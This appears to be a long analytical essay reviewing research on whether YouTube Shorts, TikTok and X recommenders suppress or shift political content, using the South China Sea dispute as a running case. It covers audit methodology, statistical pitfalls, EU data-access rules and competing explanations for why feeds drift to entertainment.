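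The experiments could reliably detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04, so they would probably have detected a large immediate change in opinion. They did detect small effects from the starting video. Among moderates with the slanted recommender, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. So videos could change opinions on this site, even though changing the recommender rarely did.

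The recommender sometimes changed how long people stayed. In the third experiment, slanted recommendations kept moderates who started with a liberal video on the site 7.3 minutes longer. In the first, moderates who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner. These differences are large, since average watch time across the experiments was 23 minutes. A platform that optimises for watch time could therefore have a reason to adjust political slant even if doing so changes nobody's opinions.

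The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by showing 1,032 recruits a sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Participants could not choose the videos, which makes the experiment more like a swiped feed. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their views.

A twenty-three-minute session is long compared with most persuasion experiments, but it can't show much about the effects of years of watching. It also can't show whether people return to the same channels, discuss the videos with friends or gradually stop seeing other views. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed effects on a small group of susceptible people. The experiments also tested only recommendations that YouTube made without personalisation.

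Most Americans have heard arguments about gun control for years, and the team notes that opinions may be easier to change on less prominent issues. The South China Sea is probably one of those issues for many viewers outside Southeast Asia. A viewer who has never heard of Scarborough Shoal may have no settled opinion, so the null results on gun control do not reliably predict how that person would respond.

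The experiment that added news to real YouTube feeds ran longer, for two weeks, and also found no measurable effect on polarisation. But it made recommendations more balanced, so it didn't test the effect of two weeks of one-sided videos.

### Larger effects on X

Experiments on X, mainly a text platform, have found clearer effects on attitudes. Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* describes one in which Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension reordered their feeds to show more or fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes.

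People who saw more of these posts felt colder towards the opposing party, and people who saw fewer felt warmer. The change was about two degrees on a "feeling thermometer", a scale on which people rate how warmly they feel about a group. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome who commented on the study, said this was roughly equal to three years of natural change.

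This result is compatible with Liu's, because Liu's team changed how many videos came from each side, while Piccardi's changed how much hostility people saw. A feed could have an even partisan balance and still be full of insults. The X study also took place during an election campaign, and its users' feeds already contained a lot of politics. Hostile political videos would have little chance to produce the same effect in an anonymous Shorts feed that switches to non-political videos at the first swipe.

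The psychology news site PsyPost reports on a longer experiment that randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. The experiment found that the algorithmic feed shifted political opinions to the right. The final survey included questions about the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. About 46% of participants were Democrats and 21% were Republicans, so the average result may not represent the US public. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the feeds fair.

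By contrast, an earlier study conducted with Meta found that replacing the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones had no significant effect on polarisation, according to Science Media Centre Spain. Effects may therefore depend on what a particular feed promotes, so the X results may not apply directly to YouTube or TikTok.

### What people learn when the feed changes the subject

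None of these experiments tested whether people know less about a subject because recommendations led them away from it, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. This gap is significant because losing access to information about public affairs was one of Pariser's original worries.

The closest evidence comes from the fourth experiment by Liu and colleagues. Almost 90% of participants reported learning something new about the minimum wage, and the type of sequence had no detectable effect on how much they said they had learned. But every sequence was about the minimum wage, and people can overestimate what they have learned. The news-nudging experiment measured whether people could judge claims accurately, but it added news in general rather than removing a subject from anyone's feed.

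Researchers could adapt Liu's site to show everyone the same clip about the South China Sea, then randomly assign them to a feed that stays on the dispute or one that switches to entertainment. A week later, participants could answer factual questions about the competing claims and the 2016 ruling. Some people in the entertainment group might have looked up the dispute themselves, while others might have forgotten the clip. People whose feed stayed on the dispute wouldn't necessarily answer better, since if most of their videos came from one government's broadcasters, they could learn more about the incidents but still be misinformed about the law.

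## Can outsiders tell suppression from weak demand?

With public data, outsiders usually can't tell whether a platform is suppressing a subject or whether people post and watch less about it. Critics often infer suppression when sensitive videos appear less often than others, and they may be right, since platforms openly demote some kinds of content. But creators may also make fewer videos on the subject, and viewers may swipe past them. A recommender that predicts watch time will then recommend such videos less, even without a rule against them.

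### Counting hashtags on TikTok and Instagram

*A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023), by the Network Contagion Research Institute, makes the best-known argument of this kind about China. The institute counted posts under about 60 hashtags on Instagram and on TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese. It borrowed the method from TikTok, which had compared hashtag counts on the two platforms a month earlier to rebut accusations of bias against Israel. Instagram has more users, so the institute expected it to have 1.5 to 2 times as many posts as TikTok on a popular subject.

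| Hashtags | Instagram posts per TikTok post |
|---|---|
| Pop culture | About 2 |
| US politics | More than 2 |
| Pro-Palestine | About 1.3 |
| Pro-Israel | 6.2 |
| Pro-Ukraine | 8.5 |
| Uyghurs | 11.1 |
| Taiwan | 15.3 |
| Tibet | 37.7 |
| Support for Kashmir | Less than 1/600 |

The institute saw "a strong possibility" that TikTok promotes or demotes content according to the Chinese government's interests.

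Some of the hashtags are poor measures of political content. For the South China Sea, the institute used only #southchinasea, which could appear on posts about diving holidays as well as coast guard clashes. The four Taiwan tags were #taiwan, #taiwan with a flag, #taiwanlife and #amazingtaiwan, so the ratio of 15.3 may reflect travel photographs more than arguments about sovereignty.

Post counts also test a recommender only indirectly. If TikTok stopped recommending videos about Tibet, those videos would lose views immediately, but the number of posts would fall only if creators gave up or TikTok deleted their videos.

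### Platform age, countries and audiences

In a reply for the Cato Institute, Paul Matzko pointed out that the counts covered each platform's whole history. Instagram launched in 2010 and TikTok's international version in 2017, so TikTok would have few posts on a subject that peaked before then. He gave the example of Tibet, which had spikes in US searches in April 2008 and December 2016. Only the 2016 spike supports this argument, because Instagram did not exist in 2008. Matzko added that Instagram's users are older, and that people who were students during the 2008 Tibetan uprising may still post about Tibet more than people who were small children then.

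A quick calculation shows how much platform age could explain. If a share x of the Instagram posts predates TikTok, leaving them out reduces a ratio R to

R(1 − x)

About 95% of the Instagram posts on Tibet would have to predate TikTok to bring that ratio down to 2. For the Uyghurs, the figure is 82%, which is hard to believe because the mass detentions in Xinjiang became widely known only from about 2017. Most of the Ukraine posts probably date from 2022 or later. TikTok's small audience in its early years supports Matzko's argument somewhat, but platform age alone can't explain the whole pattern. Differences in users' ages, countries and interests might explain the rest.

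Ibrahim and Girmay note in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) that the institute also did not adjust for where each platform is available. In 2020, TikTok withdrew from Hong Kong and India banned it, while Instagram remained available in both. The absence of Indian users could make TikTok's posts about Kashmir more one-sided, but it can't explain why #standwithkashmir had over 225 million posts on TikTok, about ten times the total for all the other political hashtags in the sample. The institute found it hard to imagine this happening without TikTok's knowledge. Spam or a counting error could also produce such a number, and an error would cast doubt on the other TikTok counts too.

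Matzko called for a comparison limited to a period when both platforms existed. Researchers can no longer do this with the original tool, because TikTok disabled its hashtag counts after the report came out. In a follow-up study, the Network Contagion Research Institute searched for sensitive keywords from new accounts posing as American 16-year-olds on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Platforms control search results more directly than post counts, but search results still depend on which videos exist and which ones people watch.

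### Tracking 67 accounts every hour

Ibrahim and Girmay tested a narrower claim, that TikTok suppresses one side of a political argument. From 3 to 28 April 2026, they recorded hourly public view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts, a total of 556,946 observations. The accounts took sides on US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, or Israel and Palestine, and had between about 2,500 and 22 million followers. The researchers assigned each account to a side before collecting any data. They then used three language models to identify the videos about one of these topics, and found 940.

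They measured reach as views per 1,000 followers and compared the two sides using Cliff's delta:

δ = P(a > b) − P(a < b)

Here a and b are the reach of a randomly chosen account or video from each side. A δ of 0 means neither side tends to have more reach, and a δ of 1 means every account or video on the first side has more reach than any on the second. In the table, a positive δ means the pro-Trump or pro-Israel side tends to have more reach.

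| Unit of analysis | Trump: δ | Trump: p | Israel/Palestine: δ | Israel/Palestine: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hour of each video | – | Too small for the software to represent | – | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ |
| Each video | 0.40 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.24 | 0.0004 |
| Each account | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.81 |

The gap in reach between pro-Israel and pro-Palestine videos on TikTok almost disappears when each account counts once, even though the hourly data seem to show conclusively that TikTok gives pro-Palestine videos less reach. When each of the 13 pro-Israel accounts is compared with each of the 12 pro-Palestine accounts, the pro-Israel account had more reach in only about 53% of the 156 pairs. Videos about immigration enforcement also showed no significant gap, but only 11 accounts posted about it during the period, too few to support a conclusion.

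### Why the hourly result was so misleading

A video with 10,000 views at noon will usually have about 10,000 at one o'clock, so the second observation adds very little information. Treating such repeated measurements as independent is called pseudoreplication. The design effect shows how much it inflates the sample:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of observations per video, and ρ measures how similar they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The Israel/Palestine data had 90,174 hourly observations of 450 videos, so m is about 200. Since ρ was 0.98, the design effect is about 196, and the observations contain roughly as much information as 460 independent ones. A test statistic grows with the square root of the sample size, so treating every hour as independent makes it about 14 times too large.

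Even 460 overstates the number of independent observations, because videos from one account share an audience and a style. To check this, Ibrahim and Girmay randomly reassigned the accounts to sides 3,000 times, which removed any real connection between stance and reach. A sound test should then find a significant difference about 5% of the time. The account-level test found one 4% of the time, and the hourly test 95% of the time.

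But pseudoreplication doesn't fully explain why the Trump effect fell from 0.40 among videos to 0.08 among accounts, since it exaggerates certainty without changing the effect size much. The effect probably fell because prolific accounts dominate a comparison of videos. Some accounts contributed only one video on a topic, while one contributed 164.

### Account size, video age and language

The two sides of the Israel/Palestine comparison also differed in follower count. The median pro-Palestine account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel one, but on this topic, larger accounts got hardly more views than smaller ones. If two accounts get the same number of views and one has 3.6 times the followers, the larger account will have only 28% as many views per follower, even if TikTok treats both identically.

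The pro-Israel videos also had more time to collect views. When tracking began, the median pro-Israel video had been online for 128 hours and the median pro-Palestine video for less than one. The pro-Palestine accounts posted mostly in Arabic and the pro-Israel accounts almost never did, so a difference between the sides could come from their different audiences. Among English videos alone, δ was −0.21, a slight difference in favour of the pro-Palestine side that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42).

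### What the study can't rule out

The 95% confidence intervals for δ extend to 0.49 for Trump and 0.51 for Israel/Palestine, so the study doesn't rule out effects smaller than about 0.5. A δ of 0.5 means that one side has more reach in 75% of pairs. Ibrahim and Girmay say they found no evidence of "moderate-to-large" suppression. But by a common rule of thumb, any δ above 0.474 is large, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

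Their model of individual videos, which adjusts for followers and video age, is even less conclusive. It estimates that pro-Israel videos had about 1.6 times as many views as pro-Palestine ones, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 5.4 times. Pro-Trump videos had an estimated 2.3 times as many views as anti-Trump ones, the same direction as the Republican skew in Ibrahim's earlier TikTok audit. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to show equal treatment.

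The study found that anti-Trump and pro-Palestine videos got more likes, shares and saves per view. The researchers take this as a sign of enthusiastic audiences rather than suppression, although they acknowledge that it doesn't rule suppression out. I think suppression could even produce the same pattern. If TikTok showed a video mainly to the creator's followers, it would get fewer views, but those viewers would probably like and share it at a higher rate.

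The comparison is also between two sides of the same topic, so it would show no gap if TikTok held back every video about Israel and Palestine equally. To test for suppression of a whole subject, researchers would need to compare these accounts with accounts that post about something else.

### Hundreds of thousands of videos, far fewer chains

Videos in the same recommendation chain may also resemble each other, as in the keyframe study. The main Shorts audit collected 685,842 videos, but they came from 13,626 chains, which started from only 4,542 seeds. Chains from the same seed, or from seeds about the same incident, may lead to similar videos. For the South China Sea, the audit therefore has at most about 2,124 independent observations, one per seed, and could have only a few hundred.

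The audit's main finding holds despite this. If 5% of first recommendations stayed on the dispute, the margin of error would be about one percentage point with 2,124 independent seeds and three points with 200. Either way, nearly all the chains would have left the subject. Small differences between subjects or watch times are much less reliable, and a tiny p-value from hundreds of thousands of videos is little reason to believe them. Giving each chain a single score, as Dagtas and colleagues did with the area under the relevance curve, avoids most of the problem.

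### Repeating an audit three years later

A correct analysis can go out of date. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce earlier studies of how location, watching, liking and following affect TikTok's feed. One study's published code lacked important parts, and the link to another's code was broken. The team ran the replication in January and February 2025 and spent about nine person-months on it.

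About one in four videos on TikTok was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream, and the website's structure changed several times during the study. TikTok banned five of the bots before the audit ended and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned bots so quickly that the team had to give up.

The team found that two accounts that behaved identically had feeds only 10% similar, compared with 35% in the earlier study. But elsewhere the paper gives 25–38% for identical accounts, so the size of this change is uncertain. The team also found that watching a video for longer influenced the feed more than following its creator, whereas the earlier studies had found following to be the strongest signal.

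That reversal may not reflect a change in the recommender. When Mosnar and colleagues requested the bots' data from TikTok under EU privacy law, the records contained almost all the viewing but, for most accounts, none of the likes or follows. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website. TikTok may therefore never have received the likes and follows that seemed to be weak signals. An auditor who didn't check the records could easily conclude that TikTok was ignoring a user's interest in a sensitive subject.

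### What logs and experiments would add

Platform logs could separate two quantities that public view counts combine:

Completed views = times shown × share of showings watched to the end

Suppression reduces how often a video is shown, and weak demand reduces how often people watch it when it is shown. But recommenders also show a video less when they predict that people will skip it, so few showings don't prove suppression. Researchers would also need the recommender's predicted score for each video and any record of a demotion. If two videos had similar scores but the demoted one was shown a tenth as often, that would be strong evidence of suppression.

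Logs alone can't show how people who weren't shown a video would have responded to it. If 40% of the people who saw a clip about the Spratlys watched it to the end, that may be because YouTube picked people who were already interested in the dispute. A platform could measure demand more directly by showing the clip to a random sample of viewers. It could also switch off a demotion rule for a random group and compare their feeds with everyone else's.

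Twitter, now X, ran a suitable experiment by keeping a random group of users on a timeline without algorithmic ranking. Ibrahim and Girmay cite an analysis of it that found the algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries. It also found no significant link between amplification and an individual politician's party, so results can depend on the unit of analysis even in a randomised experiment.

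### Access under EU law

Researchers have lost some of their older data sources. X ended free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024, as Boutopoulou recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026). The EU's Digital Services Act partly replaces these sources by requiring platforms with at least 45 million EU users to provide data for research on "systemic risks".

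Ohme and Seiling (2026), in *Finally, Access*, describe two ways for researchers to get platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 40(12) covers public data, and Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request non-public data, including the exposure logs and moderation records needed to test for suppression.

Even public data has been difficult for researchers to obtain. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had breached their duty to give researchers adequate access to it (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Both companies could still respond before any final decision. TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards could conflict with EU privacy law (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*).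 In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for improving access and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

The route to non-public data opened in late October 2025. One team applied for TikTok data on the first day and was rejected in February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria, according to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still approved none by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), Bruns's notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Weller also described platforms' data catalogues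 as highly superficial, so applicants may have to guess what to request.

Researchers have asked for the results of platforms' own experiments, which could be especially useful here. But a right to data doesn't oblige a company to run new experiments designed by outsiders. The focus on risks to the EU could also make it hard to justify a request about what viewers in Manila see. A more promising application might ask YouTube how often it showed EU viewers Shorts about the South China Sea and Shorts about a matched subject, such as reef diving. It could also ask for the predicted scores and any demotions for both.

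## Why might a territorial dispute diverge more?

In anonymous sessions, Shorts recommendations moved away from the South China Sea dispute at the first swipe. When a script lingered on relevant videos, videos about China's role in the world returned to the feed far more than videos about the dispute did. Neither result shows that recommendations diverge more from the dispute than from an ordinary subject of the same size, because the published audits don't include such a subject.

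At least six explanations for greater divergence remain plausible. Most viewers may find entertainment more engaging, YouTube may know too little about an anonymous viewer, the subject may be too narrow, few videos may cover it, YouTube's rules may limit it, or governments and their supporters may surround it with other material. These explanations imply different results for the South China Sea, for China in general, and for a hobby with as few videos and viewers as the dispute. Reef diving can serve as the hobby, although nobody has checked that its numbers of videos and viewers match those of the dispute.

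### Engagement and popularity

Cakmak and colleagues, who ran the main Shorts audit, write that the move to entertainment likely reflects "engagement optimization and popularity bias". Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025) quotes lead author Mert Can Cakmak as saying that YouTube pushes people towards a happier topic "so that it can increase…engagement [and] earn more money".

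The audit can't test whether people at YouTube want viewers to leave the subject. As the team acknowledges, YouTube's recommendation logic is proprietary, so the researchers could observe only which videos came up. A recommender trained to predict what people will watch could produce the same feed without anyone at YouTube having that motive.

Almost any result can also be attributed to engagement if nobody measures it. In their comparison of Shorts and longer videos, Dagtas and colleagues interpret falling anger as a sign that YouTube avoids upsetting subjects and keeps people engaged with surprising ones, and rising toxicity as a sign that it recommends toxic videos to keep people engaged. Either could be true, but the audits recorded total views, likes and comments, not how long people watched each video when YouTube recommended it.

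The basic mechanism is still easy to believe. Suppose that 2% of Shorts viewers are interested in the South China Sea and watch all of a 30-second clip about it, while everyone else swipes away after 2 seconds. The average viewing time is then

0.02 × 30 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.56 seconds

A dog video that holds the average viewer for 16 seconds would easily outrank it. For the clip to rank higher, the recommender would need to put the chance that this particular viewer is interested, p, high enough that

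30p + 2(1 − p) > 16, which means p > 0.5

PPC Land's *YouTube finds no link between upload breaks and view counts*, a trade-press report on YouTube's guidance to creators, describes video distribution as zero-sum, so a clip can lose recommendations simply because its competitors do better.

Popularity bias has a similar effect but works differently. Suppose a comedy clip has a million views, a Spratlys clip has 10,000, and 10% of the people shown either clip watch it. If YouTube divides 100,000 recommendations between them in proportion to existing views, the comedy clip gets about 99,010 and gains 9,901 views, while the Spratlys clip gains 99. The comedy clip stays 100 times as popular even though people like both equally.

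*Shorts vs. Regular Videos on YouTube* (2024) found that 1% of Shorts attracted 63% of all views of Shorts in its sample. This concentration could arise because people like the same videos, without any extra push from YouTube. The figure for ordinary videos was almost as high, at 61%, so concentration alone is unlikely to explain why popularity jumped on Shorts but rose gradually on longer videos.

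YouTube's own descriptions are consistent with both mechanisms. The company says that in its early days it ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page, which few people watched. Its current guide for creators describes performance as how people respond when YouTube offers them a video, which is a rate rather than a total. However, YouTube's June 2025 account of its content policies still lists popularity among the signals that affect recommendations.

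Researchers could separate the two by comparing clips about the dispute that viewers finish equally often but that have very different view counts. If YouTube recommends the most-viewed of these clips more often to similar audiences, that would be evidence of popularity bias. Creators can see how long people watch their own videos, so a group of news channels could supply some of the data without YouTube's help.

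Politics can be popular on Shorts. Narkar and colleagues found that political channels got more views and likes on Shorts than on longer videos, and TikTok kept recommending US politics to accounts that showed interest in it. Neither result compares politics with entertainment on Shorts, but both suggest that the size of a subject's audience matters more than whether the subject is political.

### An anonymous viewer looks like an average one

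A recommender that knows a viewer's history can tell whether they belong to the 2% who care about the dispute. In an anonymous session, it has to judge from one clip, along with things like the device and the time of day. Bayes' rule shows how much evidence it would need. If L is how many times more likely an interested viewer is than anyone else to watch a relevant clip, then after k clips

Odds of interest = starting odds × Lᵏ

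If 2% of viewers are interested in the territorial dispute, the starting odds that a viewer is interested are 1 to 49. If L is 5, the odds rise to 5 to 49 after one clip, 25 to 49 after two and 125 to 49 after three, so the chance that the viewer is interested passes 50% only after the third clip. If 10% of viewers are interested in China's role in the world, the starting odds are 1 to 9 and the chance passes 50% after two clips.

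The same rule could therefore drop both subjects after the first clip but bring China back sooner than the dispute. It would treat a hobby that interests 2% of viewers the same way as the dispute. The numbers are invented, and YouTube probably doesn't make this calculation explicitly. With a weaker signal or a smaller audience, even 50 videos might not bring the dispute back.

Most of what the audits found at the first swipe fits this explanation. Entertainment took over from both political subjects, and politics also nearly disappeared from the chains that started with general content. A Shorts feed has to play something, but YouTube seems reluctant to guess in a similar situation on its homepage. According to its help page on recommendations, people who have turned off their watch history and have little earlier history see a search bar there instead of recommended videos.

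In the watch-time simulation by Dagtas and colleagues, both subjects started without history and the script signalled interest in the same way, but China recovered far more. Some other difference between the subjects, such as audience size or narrowness, must therefore matter as well as missing history.

If this explanation is right, an anonymous session from Manila should stay on the dispute more often than one from the United States, because a larger share of viewers in the Philippines presumably care about it. No published Shorts audit seems to have tested this. Cakmak and colleagues plan to compare politically engaged user profiles with neutral ones. If the dispute quickly disappeared from the recommendations even for an account with months of Philippine news in its history, missing history would be a poor explanation.

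### Is the subject too narrow?

A territorial dispute is a small subject, so almost any change of video takes a viewer out of it. Suppose YouTube picked at random from 40,000 videos similar to the seed, 30,000 of them about China, including 2,000 about the dispute. Then 75% of recommendations would be about China, but only 5% would be about the dispute. Recommendations from a reef-diving clip would leave its subject about as often, moving to snorkelling, underwater cameras and beach holidays.

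If the topic's narrowness explained the divergence, most recommendations after a clip about the Spratlys would still be political, covering the Chinese navy, Taiwan or US foreign policy. But Cakmak and colleagues found that they were mostly entertainment.

Narrowness also doesn't explain the results when Dagtas and colleagues had a script watch every video for 3 seconds. The dispute and China in general had almost the same total relevance, although the broader subject should have had a clear lead if narrowness were the cause. It led only when the script watched relevant videos for longer. Narrowness therefore seems to matter once the feed is responding to a subject, but it doesn't explain why the feed drifts off the subject to begin with.

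Researchers could test this by scoring the same chains for increasingly broad subjects, such as Scarborough Shoal, the South China Sea, Chinese foreign policy and international politics. If narrowness were the cause, retention would rise at each level. If YouTube were sending anonymous viewers to a default feed, or holding back politics in general, retention would stay low throughout.

The limited evidence about hobbies suggests that a narrow subject can also take over a feed. In 2019, YouTube acknowledged complaints that watching one snickerdoodle recipe led to endless cookie videos. It responded by drawing recommendations from a wider set of topics.

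Cookies are a narrow subject with a very large audience, so this is another hint that audience size matters more than narrowness. But complaints don't show how common the problem was, and it predates Shorts. YouTube's solution, a deliberate effort to widen recommendations, would also move people out of any narrow subject, including reef diving and the South China Sea.

### Are there too few videos?

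The recommender had enough videos about the dispute to stay on topic throughout each chain in the main audit. Cakmak and colleagues found 2,124 seed videos, enough to fill a chain of 50 recommendations about 42 times without repeating one.

A shortage of videos would also produce a different pattern. If YouTube's algorithm favored staying on the subject but had few videos to offer, the first recommendations would be relevant and later ones would move away from the subject as those videos ran out. In the audit, however, nearly all of the fall in relevance came at depth 1, where even a tiny supply would usually be enough to fill the one place.

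The number of videos that YouTube is likely to recommend may be much smaller than 2,124. Dagtas and colleagues set no date limit for the South China Sea, so some of those videos could be old reports about incidents that few people remember. A shortage could also limit how far the subject recovers in recommendations after a viewer shows interest in it. The comparison with China in general can't show whether there is a shortage, because the team collected 1,000 seeds for each subject and doesn't report how many more were available.

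Language could make the shortage worse for some viewers. YouTube factors in the languages a person watches, so someone who watches only Malay videos might have a far smaller selection than the English-language audits suggest. None of the Shorts audits reports how many videos about the dispute exist in each language.

The effect of supply could be tested if a broadcaster or research institute uploaded hundreds of older clips at once, without any rise in public interest. If the feed then stayed on the subject more often, a shortage of videos had probably been holding it back. A collision at sea would be a weaker test because it brings many new clips but also makes more people want to watch, so greater engagement could produce the same result.

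### YouTube's rules for recommendations

In its fullest account of the recommender, YouTube writes that signals of what viewers want, such as clicks, watch time and survey answers, "can be overruled" by its responsibilities to users and society. It adds that it has used software since 2011 to keep violent videos out of recommendations.

The best-known rule concerns borderline content, which comes close to breaking YouTube's Community Guidelines. Human evaluators judge whether videos are misleading, intolerant or harmful, among other things, and YouTube trains software on their judgements to classify videos across the platform. It then demotes those classified as borderline. In 2019, this cut the time Americans spent watching borderline recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to by 70%. YouTube had extended the policy to all its markets by March 2021, aiming to keep such recommendations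 below 0.5% of views.

In January 2022, YouTube wrote that it did not proactively recommend a borderline video unless the viewer subscribed to the channel. In June 2026, YouTube's *Recommendations* did not use the word "borderline". It said that YouTube considers a channel's reputation and quality when deciding "how, when, and to whom" to show its videos. YouTube may have changed the policy or only the wording.

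If borderline demotion caused the divergence, clips with invented naval battles would disappear from the feed and accurate reports would remain. The effect should be strongest in anonymous sessions, because they have no subscriptions. But none of the Shorts audits separates misleading videos from reliable ones, so this is untested. YouTube also seems unlikely to classify most videos about the dispute as borderline, since it says borderline content makes up a fraction of 1% of what people watch.

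YouTube's preference for established news sources should have almost the opposite effect. For news and other subjects where accuracy matters, the company promotes sources that it considers reliable. After an anonymous commentator's clip about Scarborough Shoal, this rule would favour a broadcaster's report on the same subject. YouTube has described the preference as applying to search results and "Up next" panels, without mentioning the Shorts feed. If the preference is weaker there, that might help explain why news disappears from Shorts so quickly.

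### YouTube's rules for advertising

The advertising rules, which determine whether a video can earn money from ads, are separate, although discussions of suppression often miss this distinction. As of April 2026, YouTube's *Advertiser-friendly content guidelines* cover both Shorts and longer videos and are more permissive about territorial disputes than creators might expect.

| Type of video | Stated effect on recommendations | Effect on advertising |
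|---|---|---|
| Borderline | YouTube demotes it | Many can't earn ad revenue |
| News from a source YouTube considers reliable | YouTube promotes it in search and "Up next" | None stated |
| Non-graphic educational coverage or discussion of war | None | Can earn ad revenue |
| Raw, non-graphic footage of armed conflict without educational context | None specific, but software may exclude it as violent | Limited or no ad revenue |
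| Graphic footage of injury or death in war | Software may exclude it as violent | No ad revenue |
| Exploits a "sensitive event", such as a conflict | Unclear | No ad revenue |

Territorial disputes aren't on YouTube's list of controversial issues, which covers subjects such as abuse, suicide and abortion. The guidelines allow ads on reports of police spraying water on civilians in a riot, so a news report about a coast guard ship spraying a supply boat would presumably qualify for ads too. Raw footage might not, if YouTube treated the incident as armed conflict.

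The rule on sensitive events is the hardest to interpret. In some circumstances, it lets YouTube stop ads on any content related to such an event, even if the content isn't graphic. It also refers to reducing exploitative content in "prominent and monetized features" and to taking "a variety of actions". This could include recommendations, but YouTube doesn't say so.

YouTube says in *My channel is approved to monetize FAQs* that it doesn't use monetisation status to decide how videos display. PPC Land reports a stronger statement, that the search and recommendation system has no information about which videos earn revenue. Outsiders can't check this, but it is more specific than a general denial.

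YouTube's *Upcoming and recent ad guideline updates* lists a rule from March 2022 that blocks ad revenue for content that exploits, dismisses or condones the war in Ukraine, but there is no such rule for the South China Sea. Yet Dagtas and colleagues found higher relevance for the Russia–Ukraine war than for the South China Sea in both viewing conditions. If advertising rules drove recommendations, the reverse would be more likely, so this is weak evidence that they don't. The war's much larger audience could also explain the result.

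Advertising could still affect the feed indirectly. Tubefilter cites a survey by the marketing company NeoReach in which news and political creators had the lowest average revenue of any category. If creators earn little from videos about a dispute, they may make fewer of them, and the recommender will have less to choose from even if its rankings don't depend on advertising. A change in ad rules would then affect recommendations only after creators had time to respond, whereas a direct effect would appear almost immediately.

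### Favourable videos from states and their supporters

Governments can also influence which videos are recommended alongside those about a dispute. If a state broadcaster and sympathetic creators publish many videos about Chinese food, cities and scenery, a recommender that selects videos similar to a clip about China will often pick one of theirs, even if it has no bias towards the Chinese government's position.

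The best evidence of such publishing concerns other subjects, including the Xinjiang videos from state outlets and Uyghur vloggers described earlier. Domino Theory summarises a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute on a network of pro-China channels that promote one another's videos. Chinese officials have shared some of these channels' content, and some of the creators have appeared on the state channel CGTN, but the creators deny that the government funds their videos directly.

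These videos can be hard to classify. Domino Theory describes one called "No Wonder the West Think There are NO Jobs in China!", a tour whose main evidence for its title is a park full of people on a Thursday. A model that reads only the title would probably label it as politics, though it might look like a travel video to someone watching with the sound off. In Domino Theory's informal test, ordinary travel vlogs also led back to the more political channels.

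The thumbnail study found that recommendations on Shorts led mostly to unrelated entertainment. If organised publishing explained the divergence, the recommendations would leave the dispute but often stay on China, with videos of beaches on Hainan, high-speed trains and street food. In a feed where 2% of videos were about China, organised publishers would account for only 1% of the feed even if they produced half of those videos.

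Organised publishing could matter more on longer videos and for people with a history of watching videos about China. Dagtas and colleagues may already have the data for a first test. Some of their search phrases concerned the 2016 ruling and sovereignty, while others included "mutual benefit" and "Maritime Silk Road", phrases Chinese diplomats often use. The researchers could split the seed videos by search phrase and check whether the second group leads to more videos from state-linked channels. YouTube's labels for publishers with government or public funding would identify some of these channels, but not independent creators who support a government.

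A fair test would also include publishers from the other claimants. The Philippine coast guard regularly publicises encounters at sea, and Vietnamese and Philippine broadcasters report their own governments' positions. Researchers who looked only for Chinese publishers could mistake a general feature of the dispute for a Chinese campaign.

### What the three subjects would show

The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own. A tick means that published audit data are relevant to the prediction, whether or not they confirm it.

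| Explanation | South China Sea | China in general | Reef diving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted engagement and popularity bias | Gives way to entertainment ✓ | Gives way, but returns more easily because more people are interested ✓ | Same as the dispute if its audience is equally small |
| Missing history | Leaves at once and returns once the viewer has a history ✓ | Same ✓ | Same |
| Narrowness | Leaves for related politics ✓ | Mostly stays ✓ | Leaves for related hobbies |
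| Thin supply | Stays at first, then runs out ✓ | Stays for longer ✓ | Same as the dispute |
| Platform rules | Misleading and violent clips disappear, but reliable news stays | Same, though fewer videos are violent | No effect |
| Organised publishing | Leaves for favourable or apolitical videos about China ✓ | Stays on China but becomes more favourable | No effect |

Missing history and predicted engagement together seem to best explain the change at the first swipe. They account for its speed, the move to entertainment and the similar result for Taiwan's election. The evidence for predicted engagement is indirect, because nobody outside YouTube has measured how long people watch these clips when the recommender offers them.

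The most likely reasons the dispute recovered less than China in general are its small audience and narrow subject. The existing data can't separate the two, because the South China Sea has both. Cookies suggest that audience size matters more, but one set of complaints from 2019 is weak evidence. A shortage of videos doesn't explain the first swipe, though it may limit how many relevant videos a persistent viewer can get.

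The evidence on Shorts gives no particular reason to think that platform rules or organised publishing caused the divergence, but no audit has properly tested either explanation. YouTube could, for example, have an unpublished rule that limits recommendations of videos about territorial disputes.

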